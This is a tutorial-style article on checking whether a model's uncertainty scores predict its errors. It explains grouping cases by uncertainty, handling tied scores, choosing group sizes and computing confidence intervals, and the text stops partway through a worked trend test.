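# Testing whether a model's uncertainty predicts its errors by comparing error rates across uncertainty groups

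## The question the check answers and the terms it uses

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose a hospital uses one to label photographs of the retina "healthy" or "diseased", and it labels 900 out of 1,000 test photographs correctly, an accuracy of 90%. A doctor who has to act on the labels also needs to know which labels are most likely to be wrong, and the accuracy doesn't show that.

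Many classifiers can supply an uncertainty score with each label, which is meant to be higher when the prediction is less reliable. (A confidence score is the same thing with the order reversed.) To test whether the score can be trusted, the tester sorts the 1,000 photographs by uncertainty score, divides them into ten groups of 100, and counts the failures in each group. A failure is a prediction that counts as wrong under a rule the tester fixed beforehand. A worthless score would put about 10 failures in each group, and a perfect one would put all 100 in the most uncertain group. A realistic result might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 14, 22, 38 from the least to the most uncertain group (these numbers are invented). A doctor who rechecks only the last group would then catch 38 of the 100 errors and recheck 62 correct labels.

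### What the groups estimate

The check estimates a conditional probability, P(failure | uncertainty score = u), which is the share of cases with score u on which the classifier fails. Nobody can count this share directly, since hardly any two test cases will have the same score, such as 0.3127. Uncertainty groups, which papers often call bins, therefore pool cases with similar scores. A group's error rate estimates the average of P(failure | u) over the scores in that group, so ten groups approximate a curve of unknown shape with ten constant values. In the example, the last group has an error rate of 38%, but the probability of failure may well rise within the group. The classifier could fail on 25% of the photographs at the start of the group and 60% of those at the very end.

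Because the groups are equal in size, their error rates always average to the overall error rate, here 10%. A better uncertainty score concentrates the same 100 errors in fewer groups without changing the classifier's accuracy.

### The common scores

The score that takes the least computation uses only the classifier's ordinary output. A neural network classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as class probabilities. The score is one minus the highest class probability. For example, if three classes get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.3.

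Entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, uses the probability pₖ of every class k instead of only the highest. With logarithms to base 2, a 0.9/0.1 split between two classes gives 0.47 and an even split gives 1. For two classes, entropy puts cases in the same order as one minus the highest probability, so the groups are identical. With more classes, the orders can differ. For example, one minus the highest probability is 0.4 for both (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37.

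Other scores measure the disagreement among several predictions for the same input. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step. If the user leaves it on at prediction time and runs the same photograph through the network many times, the outputs vary, and their standard deviation can serve as the score. The disagreement can also come from an ensemble of several separately trained networks, which requires more training and memory.

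Class probabilities need some adaptation for language models, because a language model writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the answer probability as the direct counterpart of a class probability. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give about 0.68. Each additional token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to get low probabilities even when they are good, and many researchers correct for length.

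*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty in a way that discounts differences in wording. The method samples ten answers to the same question, puts two answers in one cluster when each implies the other, and takes the entropy over the clusters, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If seven samples share one meaning, two share another and one stands alone, the entropy calculated from the share of samples in each cluster is 1.16 bits. If all ten agree, it is 0. Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy reached an average failure AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy that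 ignores meaning.

The last common score is stated confidence, the number the model writes when the user asks how sure it is. A similar score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next word after it is shown its own answer.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish entropy, which describes the whole spread of answers a model might give to a question, from answer probability, which describes one particular answer. The difference matters when software draws the answer at random from that spread, as is common with language models. If a model puts 95% on Paris and 5% on Lyon, its entropy is low, yet one user in twenty receives Lyon, and only the low probability of that answer indicates the error.

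No uncertainty score is best in every setting. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty scoring methods on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models, using trivia questions, school mathematics and programming tasks. Two methods that measure agreement among sampled answers did best overall, but how well a method worked depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

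*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) offers a theoretical basis for this variety. It defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects, under the model's own probabilities, after taking the best available action. Squared error gives variance, and logarithmic loss gives entropy. A loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one gives one minus the highest class probability. Each measure is computed from the model's own probabilities, which may not match reality, so we need to count actual errors to test whether the measure predicts them.

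### Ranking quality and calibration

An uncertainty score can be judged separately on ranking quality and calibration. Ranking quality is how well the score ranks wrong predictions above correct ones, whatever its numerical scale. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of predictions with a stated error probability of 20% should be wrong.

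Suppose a classifier states error probabilities of 0.40 for photograph A and 0.10 for photograph B, and such probabilities are accurate in the long run. Halving every stated probability would lower A's to 0.20 and B's to 0.05. Both would be far too low, but A would still rank above B.

The uncertainties are no longer calibrated, but their sorted order has not changed, so every group holds the same cases and failures as before. Any other transformation that keeps the order also leaves the groups unchanged. Rescaling different parts of the data by different factors can change the groups, because cases from one part can then move past cases from another in the sorted list.

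A score can also be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank anything, such as one that assigns a 10% error probability to every photograph in the hospital example.

The first situation occurs in engineering practice. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations of air pressure on car bodies. The rank correlations between uncertainty and error ranged from about 0.55 to 0.73. One method's raw uncertainty values needed recalibration before they could be used as error margins, but their ranking could still show an engineer which regions to review.

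The average probability a classifier assigns to its errors cannot by itself establish miscalibration, which requires comparing the stated probability with the error rate among all the cases that received it. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the highest softmax probability to detect errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The failure AUROC was 93%, yet the highest probability averaged 80% on the misclassified images, which they take as a sign that the probabilities mislead. A perfectly calibrated classifier could give the same average. If it assigned 80% to a quarter of the images and 100% to the rest, it would err on 5% of the images, almost exactly the error rate of their network, and every error would carry 80%. A 2017 study by Guo and colleagues did compare stated probabilities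 with error rates, and CREATIS-MYRIAD, a medical-imaging group, cites it in a 2026 tutorial for the finding that softmax probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

The tutorial introduces grouping test cases by uncertainty as a way to measure calibration, which can confuse a newcomer because the same groups are also used to test ranking. To test ranking, one checks whether the error rates rise from group to group. To test calibration, one checks whether each rate equals the probability the model stated.

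### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers sort uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input or the labels, and more training would not remove it. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which no model can answer without knowing which country is meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as events after the end of its training data.

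With an ensemble, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are usually separated by subtraction. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. If two networks both give a photograph a 50% chance of showing disease, the total and the aleatoric part are both 1 bit, and the epistemic part is 0 because the predictions are the same. If one network instead gives a 100% chance and the other 0%, the averaged prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is 0, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

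The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the subtraction suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses a coin toss to show that the split depends on the chosen model of analysis. The toss counts as chance until someone measures the coin's physical state, and then the same uncertainty counts as a lack of knowledge. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025) considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each of which gives its prediction a probability of 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty can be maximal if it is defined by how much the models disagree, but it is near zero if it is defined by how many models remain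 plausible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the subtraction only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate is sometimes very poor.

The check doesn't require settling any of this, because it only involves ordering cases and counting failures. The distinction matters more afterwards, when someone must decide how to handle a group with many errors. CREATIS-MYRIAD advises running other tests on a patient whose image is ambiguous, and collecting more training data where the model lacks knowledge.

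### Where the check comes from

The idea of letting a machine reject its hardest cases is nearly seventy years old. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read characters blurred by bad printing or noisy equipment, and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Under the resulting rule, as stated in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), the machine rejects a case when its highest class probability is below 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. If a rejection is penalized a tenth as much as an error, the machine should reject every case whose highest class probability is below 0.9. This threshold assumes calibrated probabilities, but someone who only wants to reject the 10% of cases most likely to be wrong just needs a good ranking.

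Medical statisticians used the same kind of grouping, sorting people by predicted risk of disease and counting illnesses instead of failures. *A general cardiovascular risk profile* (1976) reports results from the Framingham Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. The tenth of people at highest predicted risk accounted for about a fifth of coronary heart disease over eight years and about a third of three other cardiovascular conditions. With an uninformative prediction, that group would have accounted for a tenth of the cases. *Composite scoring* (1987) reports close to half of all cardiovascular events in the top tenth. Hosmer and Lemeshow had turned the grouping into a formal test in 1980. As *A cautionary note about assessing the fit of logistic regression models* describes, the test sorts the observations by predicted probability, forms groups, and compares the observed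 counts with the expected ones.

Hendrycks and Gimpel made error detection a standard task for modern neural networks, with the softmax probability as the baseline. A year later, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) published *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, a study that closely resembles the hospital example. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, and tested them on 53,576 photographs. They left dropout on and used the mean of the repeated outputs as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty score. One photograph scored 1.0 on every pass, so its standard deviation was zero. Another had a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, and the resulting label, "diseased", was wrong.

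They then sorted the test photographs by spread and set the most uncertain aside for a doctor. When they set aside the most uncertain fifth, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they set aside a random fifth. The 87% is also the overall accuracy, so these numbers imply an error rate of roughly 25% or more in the most uncertain fifth and 10% or less in the rest. Accuracy also improved on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs not used in training.

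The ordinary softmax output did much worse. Leibig and colleagues used its entropy as an uncertainty score, and for mild disease, referring up to about 30% of cases by this score was worse than referring at random. Yet Hendrycks and Gimpel had success with nearly the same score. The difference may be partly due to how success was measured, since the retinopathy comparison measured how well the network separated sick from healthy eyes among the remaining cases, not how many errors the score caught. Even so, a score's success on one task is weak evidence that it will work on another.

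### What people use it for

The most direct use is human review. Leibig and colleagues compare it to a junior doctor consulting a senior colleague when unsure, and some of the cases they referred were ones a doctor would also want to see again. With the cut-off at a spread of 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred photographs came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of those not referred.

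If no reviewer is available, the system can abstain, which lowers its coverage, the share of cases it answers. Farquhar and colleagues have a language model refuse the questions with the highest semantic entropy and measure its accuracy on the rest. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey such systems and distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could belong to more than one class, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. These correspond roughly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

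Researchers also use the check as evidence for a larger claim, that a model has some knowledge of its own limits. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) is subtitled "Enabling Machine Learning Models to Know When They Do Not Know", and such language is common in the field. Supporting a claim of self-knowledge is harder than justifying referral, because it requires finding out why high scores and errors go together. A hospital that wants to send the right photographs to a doctor doesn't need to know why.

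## Defining failure, choosing a score and forming the groups

The check has seven steps, and anyone with a list of predictions, uncertainty scores and correct answers can do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. The result depends more on what the tester decides before counting and how they treat cases with identical scores than on the arithmetic.

### 1. Fix the failure rule

The tester writes down what counts as a failure before looking at any scores. For a classifier, a failure is usually any prediction that differs from the correct class. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule for image classifiers. The rule requires only labels, some of which may be wrong, and makes results easier to compare across studies, but it treats all errors alike.

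Often only one kind of error matters. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) describes a factory where a network inspects product surfaces and a human inspects the products the network is uncertain about. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 products may leave the plant with a defect. Scrapping a good product wastes money but doesn't break that limit, so the tester might count as failures only the defective products that the network labelled good.

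With this narrower rule, the tester should group only the products labelled good, since a product labelled defective can't be a failure. Including those labelled defective would put cases that can't fail into the uncertain groups and make the score look worse than it is. The narrower rule also leaves fewer failures to count, so the test set has to be larger.

Free text has no fixed list of classes to compare with, but when the text is program code, the tester can run it. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, a 2026 study, separates programs that pass the tests in MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, from those that fail.

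For other text, the tester can require an exact match with a reference answer. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it marks "It's Paris" wrong when the reference is "Paris". The tester can instead use a judge model, a second language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a verdict. A judge model can accept differently worded answers, but it also makes errors, and these may be related to the uncertainty score. The tester should keep the judge's version and prompt fixed, and compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones. The rule for failure also has to cover refusals and malformed answers, because dropping them later changes the error rate.

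### 2. Fix the score

A score includes every setting that affects its value, such as the prompt and the number of samples or dropout passes. For stated confidence, changing the prompt alone can reorder the cases almost completely. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three prompt formats for eliciting confidence. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.60 as the minimum correlation for calling the confidence stable across formats. Every pair of formats fell well short, and one pair had a correlation of −0.07. A good result with one prompt is therefore little reason to trust the score from another.

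The failures must come from the same predictions as the score. Suppose a single pass through the network gives a photograph a 52% chance of showing disease, but 50 dropout passes average 47%. The label changes from "diseased" to "healthy", which may turn a failure into a correct prediction or the reverse. If the score comes from the 50 passes, the tester should count failures among the averaged predictions.

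Jaeger and colleagues point out that a score which changes the classifier in this way also changes the failures it is tested on. A method that lowers accuracy may add failures that are easy to detect, which makes its ranking quality look better. The tester should report accuracy next to the group error rates so that readers can see this. With semantic entropy, the tester also has to decide which sampled answer counts as the prediction, and should choose the one a user would receive.

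### 3. Use data that neither training nor tuning has touched

On its training examples, a network usually makes fewer errors than on new cases and often assigns higher probabilities to its answers, so those examples can't show how the score will perform in use. If someone then tries twenty scores on the same photographs and keeps the one whose error rate rises most steeply with uncertainty, part of that rise is luck. The final check therefore needs a fresh set of cases, and all photographs of one patient should be on the same side of the split.

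The error rate also depends on the mix of cases in the test set. In *Probabilistic learning for pulsar classification*, Andrianomena (2022) trained networks to distinguish pulsars, rotating stars that emit regular radio pulses, from radio interference. The test set had 199 pulsars and 199 other signals, although only about one signal in 50 in the original data was a pulsar. One model missed 4.6% of the pulsars and mislabelled 1.6% of the other signals, so its error rate was about 3.1% on the balanced set but would be about 1.7% on the original mix. A balanced set is reasonable for studying both classes equally. Estimating how many errors to expect in daily use requires a test set with the everyday mix, or cases weighted to match it.

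### 4. Sort the cases and deal with ties

The tester now sorts the cases from the lowest uncertainty score to the highest. Identical scores complicate this step, and they are common, especially when a language model states its confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most frequent numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers. Under one of the prompts in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, 13,121 of 15,000 responses had a stated confidence of 90 or more.

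Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have a stated confidence of 95%, 60 of those 400 are wrong, and the tied answers fill exactly four groups of 100. Their order within the tie is arbitrary. In random order, each group would get about 15 failures. If the correct answers happen to come first, the groups get 0, 0, 0 and 60 failures, and the plot shows a steep rise caused only by the order of the tied answers.

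This can happen by accident when Python sorts pairs of the form (uncertainty, failed), because it breaks ties by the second entry and so puts the failures last within each set of tied cases. Other sorting routines keep tied cases in their original order, so a file arranged by subject or difficulty can also create a false pattern.

In *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, Pernot (2023) examined how the order of cases with tied uncertainties affects calibration results, using 13,885 predictions of molecular energies that had only 138 distinct uncertainties. With 15 equal-count groups, one measure of calibration error was 0.05 in the original order and 0.13 when tied cases were sorted by error size, a deliberate worst case. Random reordering changed the measure much less, but it could still reverse a test's result. Two tests rejected perfect calibration in the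 original order, but one accepted it in about 8% of the random orders and the other in about 34%.

If there are only a few distinct scores, the simplest remedy is to make each one its own group and report the number of cases in it. To keep the groups the same size, the tester can instead spread the failures evenly over the tied cases. In the example, each of the 400 answers would count as 0.15 of a failure, whichever group it lands in. This gives the same result as averaging over all possible orders of the tied cases. Pernot asks researchers to report how much their results change when they reorder tied cases.

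A finer score can also break ties. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that the language model Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidences on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and stated exactly 95% more than half the time. They replaced the stated number with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the first digit has a 70% probability of being 9 and a 30% probability of being 8, and the second has a 60% probability of being 5 and a 40% probability of being 0. The first digit averages 8.7 and the second averages 3, so the score is 87 + 3 = 90.

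On SST-2, this method produced 630 distinct values instead of eight. With the original eight, a user could reject 23.6% of the sentences and get 97.9% accuracy on the rest, or reject 39.7% and get 98.7%, with no option in between. With the finer score, rejecting 28.1% was enough for 98% accuracy. But the ranking hardly improved, with the average failure AUROC across four data sets rising only from 0.661 to 0.670. The method also requires token probabilities, which some providers don't release.

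Ties can change which score appears best. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five scores by the area under a curve that shows accuracy on the remaining cases as the user rejects more of them. One score, the share of four sampled answers that agreed, can take only a few values, so many cases tie. It ranked first when they joined the points of the curve with straight lines and last when they used steps. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user rejects everything. A straight line to that end point shows accuracy rising gradually as the user rejects a large set of tied cases, but no cut-off can reject only some of them.

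Ordinary classifiers also produce tied scores, because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, a probability of 0.99999999 becomes exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that such rounding affected about 82% of one network's predictions on CIFAR-10. The failure AUROC was 0.859 in 32-bit format and 0.949 in 64-bit format, so they recommend 64-bit. When the score is one minus the highest probability, adding up the probabilities of the other classes gives the same score and avoids most of the rounding.

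### 5. Cut the list into groups

Equal-count groups contain the same number of cases, while equal-width groups cover score ranges of the same width, such as 0 to 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.10.

The main argument for equal counts is that no group's failure rate is then unreliable merely because the group is small. One additional failure raises the failure rate by 1 percentage point in a group of 100, but by 12.5 points in a group of 8. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) uses equal counts because the error in a group's estimated failure rate shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so halving the error takes four times as many cases.

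Equal-width groups can become that small because most classifiers give most cases low uncertainty. In the pulsar study, Andrianomena used seven groups for the 398 test cases, but the plot has only five points per model because some groups were empty. The choice of range may explain the empty groups. The study used entropy with natural logarithms, which can't exceed 0.693 for two classes. If the seven groups divided the range from 0 to 1, the top two began at about 0.71 and 0.86, so no case could have fallen into them. Dai and Wang warn that most equal-width groups are also sparse or empty when cases are grouped by stated confidence.

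An equal-width group, such as 0.20 to 0.25, covers the same scores in every hospital, whereas the most uncertain tenth of cases might start at 0.15 in one hospital and 0.30 in another. Equal-width groups are therefore useful when the tester cares about particular values, such as a cut-off already in use. A compromise is to choose boundaries that give equal counts on one data set and keep them for later ones. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates* takes its boundaries from the training data. A separate held-out set is safer, because a network's uncertainty scores on its training examples may be unusually low, which would put too many new cases in the upper groups.

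The data can also determine the boundaries. With cases sorted by uncertainty, isotonic regression merges neighbours wherever the error rate would otherwise fall, until the rates never decrease. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), on insurance pricing, recommends it for inspecting calibration because it has no settings to choose. However, it is a poor way to test whether errors rise with uncertainty, because it forces the rates to rise or stay level even when the scores are random. It also overfits at the ends. If the most uncertain case is a failure, it can form its own group with an error rate of 100%. The guide advises merging the smallest groups at the ends with their neighbours.

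Using more groups follows the underlying curve more closely but leaves fewer cases in each group. Pernot advises at least 30 cases per group. That is a low minimum when failures are rare, since 30 cases with an error rate of 1% will usually contain no failures. The pulsar model with the 3.1% error rate made about 12 errors, which is very few to divide among seven groups. Andrianomena declined to report a correlation between uncertainty and error because the correlation depended too much on the number of groups.

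Ten groups is a reasonable choice for 1,000 cases and 100 failures, because it leaves an average of ten failures per group. The tester should choose the number of groups before counting failures, then repeat the count with, say, five and twenty groups to see whether the pattern persists.

### 6. Count the failures in each group

For the hospital's 1,000 retina photographs, suppose the classifier again makes 100 errors, but the score ranks them somewhat less well than in the earlier example. The (invented) counts are:

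| Group, from least to most uncertain | Failures among 100 cases | Error rate | Failures in this group and all more uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 99 |
| 3 | 3 | 3% | 97 |
| 4 | 4 | 4% | 94 |
| 5 | 6 | 6% | 90 |
| 6 | 8 | 8% | 84 |
| 7 | 11 | 11% | 76 |
| 8 | 15 | 15% | 65 |
| 9 | 20 | 20% | 50 |
| 10 | 30 | 30% | 30 |

The most uncertain group has an error rate of 30%, three times the overall rate of 10%. A doctor who rechecked the 200 photographs in the two most uncertain groups would find 50 errors, half of the total, compared with about 20 in 200 photographs chosen at random. The error rate among the other 800 photographs is 6.25%.

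The less uncertain half still contains 16 failures, an error rate of 3.2%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm a missed error can do, not on whether the rates rise without exception. The small increases at the top of the table are weak evidence by themselves, since groups 1 and 2 differ by a single photograph.

The top group's error rate depends on the group's size. Splitting the same photographs into five groups of 200 gives 3, 7, 14, 26 and 50 failures, and the top group's rate drops from 30% to 25%, although neither the classifier nor the score has changed. Two studies' error rates for their "most uncertain group" are comparable only if those groups contain the same share of cases.

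### 7. Plot the error rates against the overall rate

The plot shows the groups on the horizontal axis, from least to most uncertain, and their error rates on the vertical axis, which should start at zero. A horizontal line marks the overall error rate, so readers can see how far each group is from it. If the score did not predict errors, the points would scatter around this line. Each point should have an interval showing how much it could vary by chance.

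Many published plots have a diagonal line instead, which marks where the error rate equals the score. That line tests calibration, and it makes sense only when the score is meant to be a probability of error, which entropy is not. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it errs on 10% of such cases, but their entropy is 0.325 with natural logarithms. Andrianomena judges calibration by the gap between each group's error rate and its average entropy, and by that measure even this classifier would seem badly calibrated. The horizontal line avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the scale of the score.

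### Grouping by error instead of by uncertainty

Some researchers instead group the cases by whether, or how badly, the model erred, and then compare the uncertainty of the groups. This estimates how often the uncertainty was high when the model was wrong, whereas grouping by uncertainty estimates how often the model is wrong when its uncertainty is high.

In the table, the two most uncertain groups contain 50 of the 100 failures and 150 of the 900 correct predictions. Grouping by error gives the share of failures (50%) and of correct predictions (17%) that had high uncertainty, while grouping by uncertainty gives the share of highly uncertain predictions that were wrong (25%).

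Now suppose a better classifier makes only 10 errors in 1,000 predictions, and that 50% of its errors and 17% of its correct predictions are again highly uncertain. A plot of uncertainty by outcome would look the same as before. But the highly uncertain cases now consist of 5 errors and about 165 correct predictions, so only about 3% of them are wrong, compared with 25% for the first classifier. A doctor deciding whether to recheck a photograph needs this percentage, and can't get it from the plot without also knowing the overall error rate.

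Lalchand and Eilers (2025), in *Shared Stochastic Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*, grouped predictions by error in a study of quasars, which are very bright galaxies powered by black holes. Their model predicts quantities such as the black hole's mass. They divided the range of absolute errors into five equal intervals and averaged the predicted uncertainty in each. Average uncertainty rose with error, but only slightly among the smaller errors. They caution that the groups contained different numbers of quasars, which adds noise.

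A flat start like this can occur even when the uncertainties are accurate, because a very uncertain prediction can land close to the truth by luck. Suppose each prediction's error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for half the predictions and 0.3 for the other half, and the model reports these values exactly. The plot still barely rises at first, because the average reported uncertainty is about 0.15 for errors below 0.05 and 0.16 for errors between 0.05 and 0.10. It reaches almost 0.30 for errors above 0.3.

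*Uncertainty Estimation for Heatmap-based Landmark Localization* (2022) uses both directions for networks that locate specific points in images. It forms one set of equal-sized groups by predicted uncertainty and another by actual error. The overlap between corresponding groups is the number of cases in both divided by the number in at least one. If two groups of 100 share 50 cases, the overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33. Even ideal uncertainties would not usually produce an overlap of 1, for the same reason as with the quasars.

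Grouping by outcome is still the right way to find out how many failures a score would miss. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares the entropy of passing and failing programs and finds that failing programs often have low entropy, so a reviewer who inspected only the high-entropy programs would miss many of the faulty ones. A table of failures and cases per uncertainty group contains the same information. The tester can divide each group's failures by its number of cases to get the error rate, or by the total number of failures to get the group's share of all failures.

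## How many cases are needed to tell a pattern from chance

If the hospital repeated the check on another 1,000 photographs, the failure counts would differ somewhat. Even if the uncertainty score were unrelated to the errors, the ten groups would rarely have exactly 10 failures each. With 100 photographs per group and an overall error rate of 10%, the counts vary with a standard deviation of about 3, so the highest is typically around 15 and the lowest around 6. Someone who looks for a contrast after counting will therefore usually find one group with more than twice as many failures as another.

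The relative uncertainty in a group's error rate depends mostly on how many failures the group contains. When failures are rare, a count of k failures varies by about √k from one test set to the next. A count of 4 varies by about 2, or 50%, while a count of 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. A group with 4 failures in 1,000 cases has a lower error rate than a group with 4 in 100, but both rates are uncertain by about 50% of their value.

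### Intervals for one group

A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals would include the true error rate in 95% of repeated test sets. The textbook formula is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed error rate and n is the number of cases. The formula assumes that p̂ follows a normal distribution, and it is inaccurate when there are few failures. For the first group in the hospital's table, with 1 failure in 100 cases, it gives an interval of −1% to 3%. For a group without failures, the interval has zero width.

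*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula on simulated benchmark results with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The formula does much worse when errors are rare. If a group's true error rate is 1%, a sample of 100 has no failures 37% of the time. In those samples, the interval has zero width and misses the true rate, so overall the 95% intervals contain it only about 63% of the time.

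The Wilson interval fixes most of this. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96,

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. It leaves out a possible true rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, would be below 2.5%. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both intervals.

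A third option is the Hoeffding bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed rate is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true rate. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69/200) = 0.136, or about 14 percentage points either way. The bound holds for any number of cases and any true rate, but it doesn't narrow for rates near zero, which vary less, so it is very wide for groups with few failures.

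The methods give these intervals for the first and last groups:

| Method | Group 1 (1 failure in 100) | Group 10 (30 failures in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | −1.0% to 3.0% | 21.0% to 39.0% |
| Wilson | 0.2% to 5.4% | 21.9% to 39.6% |
| Exact | 0.03% to 5.4% | 21.2% to 40.0% |
| Hoeffding | 0% to 14.6% | 16.4% to 43.6% |

By any of them, the last group has more errors than the first. The size of the difference is much less certain, since the last group's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to more than 100 times the first group's.

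Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact one, which is usually wider than it needs to be. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong data, after simulations with 15 to 100 cases. But the Wilson interval can miss the true rate too often when that rate is very low. With 100 cases and a true rate of 1%, it contains the true rate 92% of the time, compared with 98% for the exact interval. The exact interval is safer for the least uncertain groups, where someone may want to rely on errors being rare.

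If a group has no failures, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of cases. This is because the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 3/n. A group of 100 cases without failures therefore has an upper limit near 3%. This limit is one-sided; the upper end of the two-sided exact interval is about 3.6%. The factory in the previous section, which must let through fewer than 1 defective product in 10,000, would have to check about 30,000 products and find no missed defects before it could claim to meet that requirement.

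If ten groups each have a 95% interval and the intervals miss independently, at least one will miss its group's true error rate in about 40% of test sets. When all the intervals must hold at once, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which raises the confidence level of each. With ten groups, the level becomes 99.5%, and the last group's Wilson interval widens from 22–40% to 19–44%.

These intervals also assume that every failure is correctly labelled. If a judge model decides which answers are wrong, a larger test set narrows the interval around the measured error rate but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Arawjo found that for many kinds of scores, high agreement between judge and humans does not prevent false positives. To correct for the judge's mistakes, prediction-powered inference uses a random sample labelled by people to measure how far the judge's verdicts are off on average,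 then adjusts the estimate from the full set by that amount.

The number of human labels still limits the precision. According to the formula Arawjo uses, if m of n judged cases also have human labels, the group is as informative as m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/n)) human-labelled cases, where ρ is the correlation between judge and human verdicts. With 25 human labels in a group of 100 and ρ² = 0.4, that is about 36 cases. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

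### A trend test across the groups

Most neighbouring groups in the hospital's table have error rates too close to tell apart. The last two have 20 and 30 failures, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. But the tester mainly wants to know whether errors increase over the whole list, and testing that takes far fewer cases than confirming each increase from one group to the next.

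The Cochran-Armitage test does this by comparing the groups' failure counts with a steady trend:

1. Number the groups x = 1, 2, …, 10 in order of uncertainty.
2. Subtract from each group's failures the number expected at the overall error rate, here 10.
3. Multiply each difference by the group's number and add up the results. Here the sum is 235.
4. Divide by the standard error, √(p̄(1 − p̄) Σ n(x − x̄)²), where p̄ is the overall error rate, n the size of each group and x̄ the average group number. Here it is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 8,250) = 27.2.

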